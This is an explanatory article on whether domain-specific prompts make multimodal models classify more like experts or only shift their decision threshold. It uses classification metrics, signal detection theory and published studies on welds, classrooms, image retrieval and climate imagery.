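# Do domain-specific prompts make multimodal models classify more like experts, or only move the threshold?

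## How a model's agreement with an expert is measured

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. Companies, hospitals and researchers use these models for classification that normally needs an expert, such as judging whether a weld is acceptable, whether a photograph of a retina shows disease, or whether a video breaks a platform's rules. Often the model has not been trained for the particular task, and the user's main way to influence its answers is the prompt, the written instructions given with the image or video.

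Many users write long prompts full of domain knowledge, and many report that the model's answers then match an expert's more closely. The model may have become better at distinguishing, for example, good welds from bad ones. Or it may just answer yes more or less often, which by itself changes most of the usual scores and often improves several. Telling which happened requires knowing what each score measures.

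### One photograph, two prompts

For *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Welding?*, Khvatskii, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected photographs of welds from shop floors and training centres. A welding expert judged whether each weld was good enough for recreational vehicles and boats, for aircraft, and for farm equipment. Of 95 photographs, the expert passed 43 for vehicles and boats, 26 for farm equipment and 12 for aircraft. At least 31 welds therefore passed for vehicles and boats but not for aircraft, so the right answer depends on the standard for the intended use, which the photograph doesn't show.

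The expert label is the expert's yes or no, in this case one person's judgement, and the scores below all measure agreement with it. Khvatskii and colleagues doubt that the task has a single ground truth, so they read their scores as alignment with the expert.

A generic prompt states only the question and the answer format: "Is this weld acceptable for use on a boat? Answer yes or no." A domain prompt adds domain content, so for the same photograph it might read: "You are a certified welding inspector. Reject any weld with a visible crack, with open pores, or with a groove melted into the plate along its edge. Slight unevenness of the bead is acceptable. Is this weld acceptable for use on a boat? Answer yes or no."

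That example mixes two kinds of domain content, an expert role and a short list of criteria, and users often combine them. The main kinds are these:

- Definitions explain what the class names mean. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, a benchmark of drone photographs of power lines, wrote four versions of each prompt. The barest has only the question and the possible answers, and the next adds a one-sentence definition of each defect.
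- A rubric describes what to look for at each grade, or in what order to check. Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, had models rate students from 0 to 3. Their rubric ties the lowest grade to signs such as yawning or looking away and the highest to leaning forward. The decision tree in the third power-line prompt does similar work.
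- A policy is a body of rules that an organisation has written for the people who do the job, such as a platform's moderation rules. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, used rules reconstructed from ATC-20-1, a standard for judging buildings after an earthquake, and put the ones that fitted each building into the prompt.
- An expert role names the person whom the model should imitate. On its own it contains no criterion at all.
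- Worked examples show other cases together with their answers. The fullest power-line prompt has one reference image per class. For each weld, Khvatskii and colleagues retrieved the five most similar photographs, along with the model's own earlier reasoning wherever its answer had matched the expert's.

Some prompt content gives the model information the user didn't intend to include. For example, if four of five worked examples are rejected welds, the model also gets a hint that rejection is common.

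### Four counts and the scores built from them

Suppose an expert has labelled 1,000 weld photographs and passed 200 of them. A model with a generic prompt passes 385, including 138 that the expert passed. Each photograph then falls into one of four cells, which make up the confusion matrix.

| | Expert: yes | Expert: no |
|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 138 true positives (TP) | 247 false positives (FP) |
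| Model: no | 62 false negatives (FN) | 553 true negatives (TN) |

"Positive" means only the answer that counts as "yes". Here that answer is "acceptable", so a strict inspector gives it rarely, whereas in the power-line benchmark it is "defective", so a strict inspector gives it often. Anyone comparing two experiments should first check which answer each one counts as positive.

The usual scores all come from the four cells:

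| Score | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 138 / 385 = 0.36 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 138 / 200 = 0.69 |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 247 / 800 = 0.31 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | 691 / 1,000 = 0.69 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 276 / 585 = 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2 | 0.69 |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | 0.28 |

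Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that the expert agrees with. Recall, which doctors call "sensitivity", is the share of the expert's positives that the model finds. "Specificity" is the share of the expert's negatives that the model also labels negative, or one minus the false-alarm rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Balanced accuracy gives the positive and negative classes equal weight, however many images are in each.

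Cohen's kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.691, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept to their own rate of yes answers. The expert's answer is yes for 20% of the photographs and the model's is yes for 38.5%. By chance, both answers would be yes for 7.7% of the photographs and no for 49.2%, which makes pₑ 0.569. Kappa is therefore 0.122 / 0.431, or 0.28. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

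Each of these summaries misses something. Kappa depends heavily on how evenly the answers divide. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two veterinary eye specialists who judged whether dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all of the shared answers were yes. When the researchers altered the data so that the shared answers were 27 yes and 26 no, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

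One weakness of F1 is that it ignores true negatives, so a single reported value depends on which class the paper treats as positive. For the same 60 eyes, F1 between the two specialists is 0.94 if "fit" is the positive class but 0.22 if "unfit" is, because they agreed on only one unfit eye.

Balanced accuracy does not show whether a model's errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two text models tested on when to call a software tool. The models have balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely calls the tool and the other calls it on most examples.

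If a model may also answer "cannot judge", its refusals fit none of the four cells. Zhang and colleagues found a model that left 20% of the defective items unjudged and so had a miss rate of zero, if a miss means calling a defect normal. They count refusals as errors when they compute balanced accuracy and list the refusal rate separately. That seems safer, because a domain prompt can easily change how often a model declines to answer.

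### Why precision depends on how common positives are

Recall looks only at the images that the expert called positive, and the false-alarm rate only at the negative ones. Neither changes if someone adds more negatives of the same sort to the test set. Precision does, because its denominator mixes the two groups. If H is recall, F the false-alarm rate and p the share of positives among all images (the prevalence), then

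precision = H·p / (H·p + F·(1 − p)).

As p shrinks, false alarms from the large negative group come to outnumber true finds from the small positive one. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, give the example of a program that detects blood clots in the lungs with a recall of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a test set with equal numbers of healthy and sick patients, its precision would be 95%. In a hospital where 3% of scans show a clot, its precision is 37%, so 63% of the flagged cases are false alarms. They add that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence of about 50%, so buyers tend to see the higher precision.

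Precision can mislead even within one experiment, as the weld photographs show. The expert passed 45% of the welds for boats and vehicles, 27% for farm equipment and 13% for aircraft. A model with a recall of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31 for every use would therefore have a precision of 0.65, 0.46 and 0.24 respectively. These differences would come entirely from the expert's pass rates and would not show that the model understands boats better than aircraft.

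Accuracy, F1 and kappa also change with prevalence, the share of positive cases in the test set. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which prevalence rises from 60% to 90% between two test sets and a classifier gets worse on both classes. Its accuracy, precision and kappa still rise, while its balanced accuracy correctly falls. When two prompts are run on the same images, prevalence is the same for both, so it cannot explain a difference between their scores. It still affects the size of that difference and whether a given change in the model's behavior counts as a gain or a loss.

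### The threshold and the ROC curve

Most classifiers produce a score for each image, and a threshold turns that score into a yes or no. An image that scores 0.6 is a yes if the threshold is 0.5 but a no if the threshold is 0.7.

Lowering the threshold can only add yes answers, so neither recall nor the false-alarm rate can fall. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where every answer is no to the corner where every answer is yes. Random guessing gives the diagonal between these corners, and a good classifier gives a curve far above it.

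The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so adding a constant to every score or moving the threshold does not change it. It therefore measures discrimination, meaning how well the model separates expert-positive from expert-negative images.

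A multimodal model that answers "yes" or "no" in text gives only one point, not a curve. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, point out that accuracy at such a point depends on both how well the model discriminates and how much it leans towards one answer. A whole curve requires scores. Zhou used the probability that the model would write each permitted answer as its score. Khvatskii and colleagues ran each prompt three times and averaged the answers, which allows only four values (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1) and gives a coarse curve. CLIP-type models, an older kind that only scores how well an image matches a text, need no such step.

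### Separating discrimination from the threshold

When researchers have only a recall and a false-alarm rate, they use signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study human observers. It assumes that each image gives the observer some amount of evidence for answering yes. Positive images give more evidence on average than negative ones, but the amount varies within each group, forming two overlapping bell curves. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

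Two numbers describe this picture. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation, is d' (pronounced "dee-prime"). The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks is the criterion, c. If H is recall, F the false-alarm rate and z the inverse of the normal distribution function, then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5, and z(0.84) is about 1. Proportions below one half give negative values. A d' of 0 means the model does not separate the images at all. The value of c is positive when the model is biased toward answering no and negative when it is biased toward answering yes.

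The formulas can't be used when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Zhou had this problem with a model that classified photographs of earthquake damage. The model called 10 of 37 unsafe buildings unsafe and had no false alarms on the other 28. The standard correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total, so H becomes 10.5/38 and F becomes 0.5/29. This gives a d' of 1.52 and a c of 1.35. The model separated the two groups fairly well but had a very strict threshold for calling a building unsafe, which can't be determined from its 27% recall alone.

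Both formulas also assume that the two bell curves have the same width. If the widths differ, moving the threshold changes the computed d' even though discrimination stays the same. A single pair of rates is not enough to check whether the widths are equal.

### The same model with a stricter threshold

We can test the scores on the 1,000 weld photographs. In the confusion matrix above, H is 0.69 and F is 0.31, so z(H) is 0.5 and z(F) is −0.5. Therefore d' is 1.0 and c is 0, which means the threshold is neutral.

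If a new prompt only makes the model stricter, the threshold moves up by half a standard deviation, d' stays at 1.0 and c becomes 0.5. z(H) is 0 and z(F) is −1, so recall is 0.50 and the false-alarm rate is 0.16. The model classifies 227 photographs as acceptable, including 100 that the expert passed. It misses the other 100 acceptable welds and correctly rejects 673 bad ones.

| | Neutral threshold | Stricter threshold |
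|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Precision | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| d' | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Precision, accuracy and kappa all improve, although the model separates good welds from bad no better than before. A user could truthfully report that the new prompt raised precision by eight points and brought the model closer to the expert. Only the fall in recall shows the trade-off, and a report that stresses precision may barely mention it or leave it out. High accuracy is especially easy to achieve here, since a program that rejects every weld would score 0.80, more than the model reaches under either prompt.

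A prompt that relaxes the threshold by the same amount instead raises recall to 0.84 and lowers precision to 0.30. Someone who mainly worries about losing good welds could call that an improvement.

Which of these moves raises accuracy depends on prevalence. If the expert had passed 800 of the 1,000 welds, the stricter prompt would have changed the model in the same way but cut its accuracy from 0.69 to 0.57.

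### Three views of what a domain prompt does

A prompt can affect d', and there is little doubt that it can affect c. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of text models, concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt. It is unclear what else, if anything, changes when the prompt contains domain knowledge. Three answers are in dispute, and more than one may hold for the same prompt.

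One view is that domain prompts supply missing criteria. On this view, the model can detect the pores and the groove but lacks this expert's rule for which of them to reject. Adding the rule to the prompt changes how the model ranks the welds by acceptability, which improves discrimination.

A rival view is that domain prompts mainly shift the threshold. On this view, the model classifies more or fewer welds as positive but ranks them much as it did before, and the better scores come from the kind of trade-off shown in the table above.

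The remaining view is that perception limits the model, which picks up too little of a fine crack or faint lesion for any prompt wording to help.

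## The case that written criteria improve the model's judgement

Before labelling images, a new inspector gets a written standard, some explanation and usually a few marked examples. In *From Codebooks to VLMs*, a study of climate-change images on social media, Prasse, Jung and colleagues (2026) had two domain experts go through a codebook before labelling anything. The experts then agreed with kappas of 0.84 to 0.89. A model given a generic prompt has no codebook, so its wrong answers may only reflect a different sense of "acceptable" or "engaged" from the expert's.

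The most basic use of a domain prompt is to define what counts as positive. Suppose an expert inspects four welds and passes A, which is smooth and sound, and B, which is slightly uneven but sound. The expert rejects C, which is smooth but has an open pore, and D, which is rough and cracked. A model that treats "acceptable" as "neat" ranks them A, C, B, D from most to least acceptable, so any threshold that passes B also passes C. Its AUC is 0.75, because it puts three of the four pass–fail pairs in the right order. If the prompt lists pores, but not slight unevenness, as grounds for rejection, the model can rank the welds A, B, C, D. The AUC is then 1, and a threshold between B and C reproduces the expert's decisions.

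A prompt can also name the visible features that should determine the score. *SemReward-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses videos of small children doing tasks from developmental check-ups. One task is to stand on one foot for two seconds, and its prompt covers the supporting leg and how long the child holds the pose. Without that instruction, a model could describe the child's play accurately and still give a brief wobble the same score as a full two seconds.

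On a graded scale, the prompt can define what each level means. Without that definition, a model might rate a photograph of a quiet class writing in notebooks as showing more engagement than one of a noisy class raising their hands. A rubric that puts writing at level 2 and hand-raising at level 3 would reverse that order. But a rubric may only move the borders between levels, which is the multi-level equivalent of a threshold shift.

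If models classify poorly because they lack the expert's criteria, supplying those criteria should help most where the expert's rule is hardest to infer from the class name. Adding text without relevant content should not help.

### A rubric for classroom engagement

Goyal and colleagues tested the same kinds of prompt on 1,168 photographs of whole classrooms and 300 webcam frames, each from the middle of a ten-second clip of one person learning online. Five models rated every picture from 0 ("not engaged") to 3 ("highly engaged"). GPT-4o, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL are multimodal models from 2023 to early 2025. The other two are BLIP-VQA, an older model that gives very short answers to questions about an image, and the original CLIP.

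The minimal prompt lists only the four levels. The rubric prompt adds the role of "educational observer" and describes typical behaviour for each level. The describe-first prompt asks for one sentence on what the students are doing and one on posture and gaze before asking for a rating. CLIP instead received one short caption per level, in three versions that match the prompts. The table gives accuracy and then quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises each error by the square of its distance on the scale.

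| | Scenes: minimal | Scenes: rubric | Scenes: describe first | Students: minimal | Students: rubric | Students: describe first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.1% / 0.15 | 67.9% / 0.58 | 51.8% / 0.26 | 27.7% / 0.07 | 32.3% / 0.08 | 36.0% / 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5% / 0.30 | 64.9% / 0.51 | 33.6% / 0.00 | 30.0% / 0.10 | 30.0% / 0.10 | 35.3% / −0.04 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.4% / 0.03 | 49.2% / 0.22 | 33.9% / −0.03 | 5.3% / 0.04 | 15.7% / 0.05 | 39.0% / 0.10 |
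| BLIP-VQA | 33.6% / 0.00 | 33.6% / 0.00 | 33.6% / 0.00 | 25.3% / −0.02 | 32.7% / 0.06 | 35.3% / 0.00 |
| CLIP | 14.4% / 0.10 | 24.7% / 0.26 | 67.3% / 0.60 | 37.0% / 0.04 | 31.3% / 0.07 | 35.0% / −0.04 |

On classroom scenes, the rubric raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.15 to 0.58, and the other two multimodal models improved as well. Giving every scene the most common level would produce an accuracy of 54.5% and a kappa of 0, so GPT-4o's 67.9% accuracy reflects real agreement with the labels.

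The describe-first prompt listed behaviours for the models to look for (reading, writing, resting heads, devices and raised hands). These are nearly the same behaviours as in the rubric, but the prompt did not match them to levels. With it, GPT-4o's kappa reached only 0.26, and Qwen2.5-VL's scores were exactly those of a program that answers 2 every time. The rubric's gain therefore seems to have come more from matching behaviours to levels than from naming them, although the two prompts also differ in their answer format.

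That matching was also the rule used to label the scenes. Annotators marked what each student was doing, and a formula scored each behaviour (0 for using a phone or bowing the head, 1 for leaning over the table, 2 for reading or writing, 3 for raising a hand) and averaged the scores over the students in the picture. No teacher rated the scenes. The rubric repeats the formula's pairs of behaviours and scores almost word for word. Defenders of domain prompts can fairly reply that a prompt containing the true criteria ought to work. But few users can write down their expert's rule so completely, so the gain is probably larger than most would get.

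It is also unclear how much the ranking changed. Under the minimal prompt, GPT-4o's average squared error was 0.69, close to the 0.72 it would have got by always answering 2, which suggests that it rated most scenes 2. It may already have assigned a higher probability of a 3 to classes with raised hands than to classes that were reading, while rating both 2 ("engaged"). In that case the rubric only moved the border between 2 and 3. The model's probabilities for each level would show whether this happened, but the study reports only final ratings.

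CLIP's results support the argument less well. The model reached a kappa of 0.60 with captions about mood and posture, such as "excited, curious students", but 0.26 with captions that named the behaviours, which were closest to the labelling rule.

On single students, no prompt raised any model's kappa above about 0.10, but accuracy changed a great deal, with LLaVA's rising from 5.3% to 39.0%. Under the minimal prompt, LLaVA's average squared error was 4.07, which is only possible if most of its answers were 0, the correct level for only 4 of the 300 frames. Under the describe-first prompt, nearly all its answers were 2, the correct level for 35.3% of the frames. The sevenfold rise therefore came almost entirely from switching to a common level. Repeated runs of the same prompt gave kappas between 0.008 and 0.101, so the 0.10 in the table is the best of those runs.

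GPT-4o's highest accuracy on the student set, 36.0%, is even weaker evidence because it comes almost entirely from refusals that the scoring program counted as answers. The describe-first prompt asks for details of an individual's appearance, and the model refused for about 98% of the frames. The program recorded each refusal as a 2.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the rubric worked on scenes because raised hands and phones are easy to see, whereas the student labels describe a state of mind that barely shows in one frame. They also found that CLIP's internal representations of the student frames clustered by student rather than by engagement. All four captions matched every frame about equally well, within 0.07 on the similarity scale, so a small change in wording could move nearly all the frames to a different level.

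### A prompt that changed a ranking

A measure that depends only on the order of the images would be better evidence, because shifting the threshold cannot raise it. Tharwat, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2026), in *Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval*, report such a measure for image search. The task is to find other photographs of the object in a query photograph. An ordinary search system first picks 1,000 candidates. Qwen2.5-VL then compares the query with each candidate and answers 1 for a match or 0 for no match. The probability it assigns to 1 is the candidate's score.

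The generic prompt asks whether the candidate "is similar to the query image". The object prompt asks whether exactly the same object appears, rules out objects that only look alike, and tells the model that the object may be partly hidden or at another scale. The landmark prompt does the same for buildings and monuments, and also mentions changes in viewpoint and lighting. The measure is mean average precision, which averages the precision at every rank where a correct image appears, then averages the results over all queries. A score of 100 means all the correct images come first.

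| | Mixed objects (ILIAS) | Mixed objects (INSTRE) | Landmarks | Shop products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search system alone | 33.4 | 92.6 | 60.7 | 66.5 |
| Generic prompt | 42.0 | 94.6 | 63.0 | 72.3 |
| Object prompt | 53.3 | 96.4 | 65.7 | 74.5 |
| Landmark prompt | 40.0 | 90.7 | 68.1 | 66.9 |

On ILIAS, the hardest set of mixed objects, the object prompt beat the generic one by 11 points. The landmark prompt was best for landmarks and worst everywhere else, and on INSTRE it made the results worse than not using the model. Five rewordings of the object prompt gave almost the same result, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the prompt's content mattered far more than its phrasing, as the missing-criteria view predicts. Both domain prompts require an exact match, so a general increase in strictness does not readily explain why each does best on its own kind of picture.

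A threshold shift could have contributed to these results, though it is hard to see how it could explain the whole pattern. Tharwat and colleagues ranked the candidates by combining the model's probability with the first system's similarity score, using a fixed weight of 0.5. If a prompt lowers the model's log-odds of a match by the same amount for every pair, the model's own ranking stays the same, but probabilities near 0 or 1 move less than those near the middle. Some candidates can therefore change places once the other score is added.

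The task is also simpler than most expert judgements. Whether two photographs show the same handbag is a matter of fact and doesn't depend on a contested standard like the one for welds. The generic prompt was about similarity instead, so the experiment shows that stating the right question can reorder images. The gain was smaller for a newer model that its developers had already trained to rerank search results. On ILIAS, the object prompt raised that model's score from 60.2 to 62.0.

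### Which categories gain from an explanation

In the climate study, Prasse and colleagues tested which parts of a codebook a model needs. They sorted pictures from X (formerly Twitter) along five dimensions (the animals shown, climate action, consequences of climate change, setting and type of image) and compared nine prompts on 1,038 expert-labelled pictures. The shortest prompt had a brief instruction and the category names. Others added explanations with examples, a definition of the whole dimension, an instruction to think step by step, or advice on which part of the picture to look at. A language model wrote five paraphrases of each prompt so that the result would not depend on one lucky wording.

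Explanations helped on four of the five dimensions. The largest gain was for consequences, where longer prompts raised the score by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exception was image type, with categories such as "photo", "meme" and "infographic", where the short prompt was best. The score for climate action, which the researchers consider the most abstract dimension, also rose when the prompt defined the dimension itself. Asking the model to think step by step mostly lowered the score.

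This is close to what the missing-criteria view predicts. The category "meme" needs little explanation, but a codebook has to specify whether a picture of a dry riverbed belongs under drought, rising temperature or biodiversity loss. It also fits this view that step-by-step reasoning adds little, because a model cannot work out an unstated convention by reasoning.

The score, however, is the average recall over all the categories in a dimension. Consequences has 13 categories, including "no consequences", which counts for only one thirteenth of the score. A prompt that makes a model more likely to report a consequence can raise recall on the other twelve, while lower recall on "no consequences" reduces the score only a little. Much of the 0.3 gain could come from this.

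Figures from a second, much larger collection show that the problem is real. There, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, the best of the models that Prasse and colleagues tested in early 2026, used the longer prompt on about 47,000 pictures whose labels human checkers had confirmed. It recognised only 31% of the pictures with no consequences and assigned a consequence to the rest. For the consequences themselves, recall was much higher than precision:

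| Category | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfires | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Floods | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Drought | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Rising temperature | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Biodiversity loss | 0.61 | 0.03 |

The low precision is partly due to rarity. Only 171 pictures showed biodiversity loss, so a false-alarm rate of roughly 7% is enough for false alarms to outnumber correct labels. We would need the same figures for the short prompt to tell whether the explanations caused these false alarms or reduced them. A general tendency to label pictures as showing consequences would not explain some errors, such as the 24% of sea-level pictures that the model labelled as floods. A sharper definition might reduce those errors.

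### Gains reported only as recall

Two other studies report large gains from domain prompts, but only in recall, which a more lenient threshold also raises.

For each task in the developmental videos, a clinician had recorded whether the child passed. Jiang and colleagues first gave Qwen3-VL a broad prompt asking for a summary of one area of development, such as gross motor skills. A separate language model read the summary and decided whether the child had passed. Recall was above 0.5 for only 5 of 41 tasks. The second prompt stated the exact task and the criterion for passing, and told the model to say so if the video lacked the evidence. With this prompt, recall was above 0.5 for 30 tasks and above 0.9 for seven.

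The paper gives no precision or false-alarm rate for either prompt. It does not specify which answer counts as positive, but it is almost certainly "pass", so a program that passed every child would have a recall of 1 on all 41 tasks. Most children do pass. For one task, reaching for an object at six months, 369 of 370 videos are labelled "pass". The tests used a tenth of the videos for each task, or about 37 for this one. At most one of those shows a failure, which is too few for a meaningful false-alarm rate.

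The broad prompt also had little chance of doing well in this comparison. A summary of a child's motor skills may not mention whether the child reached for the object, in which case the second language model cannot confirm a pass. The experiment shows that a model has to be told which behaviour to report, which is useful but not surprising. A harder test would name the task in both prompts and add the criterion to only one.

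The other study concerns self-driving cars, which may operate only under approved conditions. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could recognise 232 features of roads and weather that bear on those conditions, with ten photographs of each. Recall was 0.40 when the prompt only listed the 232 names. It was 0.73 with five separate prompts, each of which gave the model the role of an expert on signs, markings, scenery, weather or hazards, along with instructions on what to look for and how to decide. For weather, for example, the model had to check whether anything was falling, grade its intensity, and distinguish types of ice by size and shape.

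The researchers could not calculate precision from these data. Each photograph has only one label but may show many of the 232 features, so an extra answer may well be correct, and they had no way to check it. A model that listed every feature for every photograph would have a recall of 1. The five-expert prompt also gives the model five chances to name features in each picture, and it lets the weather expert give two answers when unsure. Both would raise recall even if the model were no better at recognising features.

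Some comparisons within the study are fairer:

| Prompt | Times the model sees each picture | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| List of names | 1 | 0.40 |
| Detailed criteria in one prompt | 1 | 0.59 |
| Five experts, short instructions | 5 | 0.59 |
| Five experts, clearer names and grouping | 5 | 0.65 |
| Five experts, detailed criteria | 5 | 0.73 |
| Five experts, only the eight closest descriptions | 5 | 0.53 |
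| List of names, then a check of each answer | 2 | 0.36 |
| Road type first, then only the features expected there | 2 | 0.22 |

Detailed criteria raised recall by 0.19 when the model saw each picture once and by 0.14 when five experts saw it. Clearer names, such as "painted speed or route number" in place of "number", probably contributed to the rise from 0.59 to 0.65. These gains did not require more calls, so they are the study's best support for written criteria. Ünal and colleagues blame the three low scores at the bottom of the table on errors in early steps that carry over into later ones. However, all three prompts restrict the answers or invite the model to withdraw some, and fewer answers per picture would also lower recall.

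They do report precision on a different set of street photographs, Mapillary Vistas, where GPT-4o had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.92. That test used only an adapted version of the best prompt, with no result for the plain list. It therefore shows that the detailed prompt can be used on common objects without producing many false alarms, but not whether the criteria raised or lowered precision.

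### Feature descriptions and random words

The idea that a description helps more than a bare class name predates most of these models. Menon and Vondrick (2022) tested it on CLIP in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*. A language model listed visual features for each class, and CLIP matched the image against all of them instead of the name alone. With the smallest version of CLIP, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.0% on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday objects. It rose by only 0.6 points on photographs of bird species, where an expert's knowledge of markings ought to matter most.

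Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, then replaced the features in descriptions such as "a waffle, which has a round shape" with random words or strings of characters. Over eight datasets, plain CLIP averaged 57.34% accuracy, CLIP with descriptions 58.56%, and CLIP with random text 58.57%. They argue that CLIP responds somewhat erratically to any single phrase, and that averaging over many phrases steadies the response whatever the added words mean. On ImageNet, their plain baseline, "A photo of a" followed by the class name, scored 62.0%. Descriptions raised that by about 1 point, compared with the original gain of 4.5.

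Meaning still helped in these experiments. Telling CLIP the general subject, such as food or pet breeds, raised the average to 58.96% without any averaging over phrases. The subject clarifies ambiguous names such as "boxer", which can mean a dog or an athlete. Combining the subject with both random text and the descriptions gave the best result, 60.21%.

Later work tried to isolate the effect of the descriptions' meaning. *If CLIP Could Talk* (2024) examined descriptions that scored well with CLIP-type models and found visual information in only 512 of 2,550 for flowers, compared with 2,672 of 5,000 for birds. In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024), Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues removed the class name from the descriptions so that the descriptions could not act as mere variations on the name. They then used a few labelled images to choose up to five descriptions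 that separated each class from its closest rivals. Accuracy on birds was 53.8%, compared with 51.8% for the unselected descriptions. For example, "sailing through the air" helps to tell an albatross from a penguin, but "is a seabird" does not. Descriptions can therefore carry useful criteria, but a language model's list of typical features is often a poor source of them.

*Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) is weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter than it looks. It uses CLIP to classify vibrations along an optical fibre, such as those from digging, walking or running water, after converting the signals into pictures. Accuracy stayed between 96.74% and 96.82% across four families of prompts, from plain names to long descriptions of what each event is not. But the classifier had also learned from 128 labelled pictures of each event, and those pictures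 largely determined its answers. With the text alone, CLIP put almost everything into one class and scored 16.67%, which is chance for six classes.

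## The case that domain prompts mainly move the threshold

A more lenient threshold alone could have produced several of the gains in the last section. On the threshold view, most domain prompts only change how readily the model answers yes and hardly affect how it ranks the images.

### What a threshold shift leaves unchanged

Before a multimodal model writes "yes" or "no", it assigns a probability to each answer. Let s(x, p) be the log-odds of yes for image x under prompt p:

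s(x, p) = ln [P(yes | x, p) / P(no | x, p)].

The score s(x, p) is 0 when both answers are equally likely and positive when yes is more likely. A model that always outputs the more likely answer therefore outputs yes whenever s(x, p) > 0.

Suppose a new prompt q adds the same constant k to every image's score, so that s(x, q) = s(x, p) + k. The model now outputs yes whenever s(x, p) > −k, which is the same as moving the threshold on the old scores from 0 to −k. Recall and the false-alarm rate rise or stay the same if k is positive, and fall or stay the same if k is negative. The AUC does not change.

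The same reasoning covers any order-preserving change, s(x, q) = g(s(x, p)), with g increasing. For example, a prompt might double every log-odds and then add 1. The model's probabilities would generally become more extreme, and its threshold would move from 0 to −0.5 on the original log-odds scale, but the ranking would stay the same.

Images are re-ranked when at least two of them change places, so that s(a, p) > s(b, p) but s(a, q) < s(b, q). No increasing function can then turn the old scores into the new ones. The AUC rises if the swaps mostly put positive images above negative ones and falls if they mostly do the opposite.

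Five hypothetical photographs of retinas, labeled A to E, illustrate the difference. A specialist finds disease in A and C. Photograph B is healthy but has a bright reflection that resembles a lesion.

| Photograph | Specialist | Generic prompt | Prompt that adds 1.2 | Prompt that explains reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | disease | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| B | healthy | 0.4 | 1.6 | −0.9 |
| C | disease | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
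| D | healthy | −1.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| E | healthy | −2.2 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Recall | | 1/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| False-alarm rate | | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0/3 |
| AUC | | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |

Both new prompts double recall, but they change different answers. Adding 1.2 turns C and D from no to yes, and a shift can only change answers in one direction. The explanation of reflections changes answers in both directions, turning B from yes to no and C from no to yes.

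### What can move the threshold

Bayes' rule shows why a stated base rate should produce a shift of this kind. If π is the share of patients with the disease, the log-odds of disease after seeing image x are

ln [P(x | disease) / P(x | healthy)] + ln [π / (1 − π)].

Only the first term depends on the image. If the prompt raises π from 20% to 80%, the second term rises from −1.39 to 1.39, which adds ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds for every image. A domain prompt can imply a base rate without stating one. For instance, telling the model to act as a specialist in a cancer clinic suggests a higher rate of disease than telling it to screen the general public.

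A warning about missed cases changes how much weight a miss gets relative to a false alarm. A user who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should want the model to answer yes once the probability of disease passes 10%, which is a log-odds of −2.2. A model that followed the warning would in effect add 2.2 to every score.

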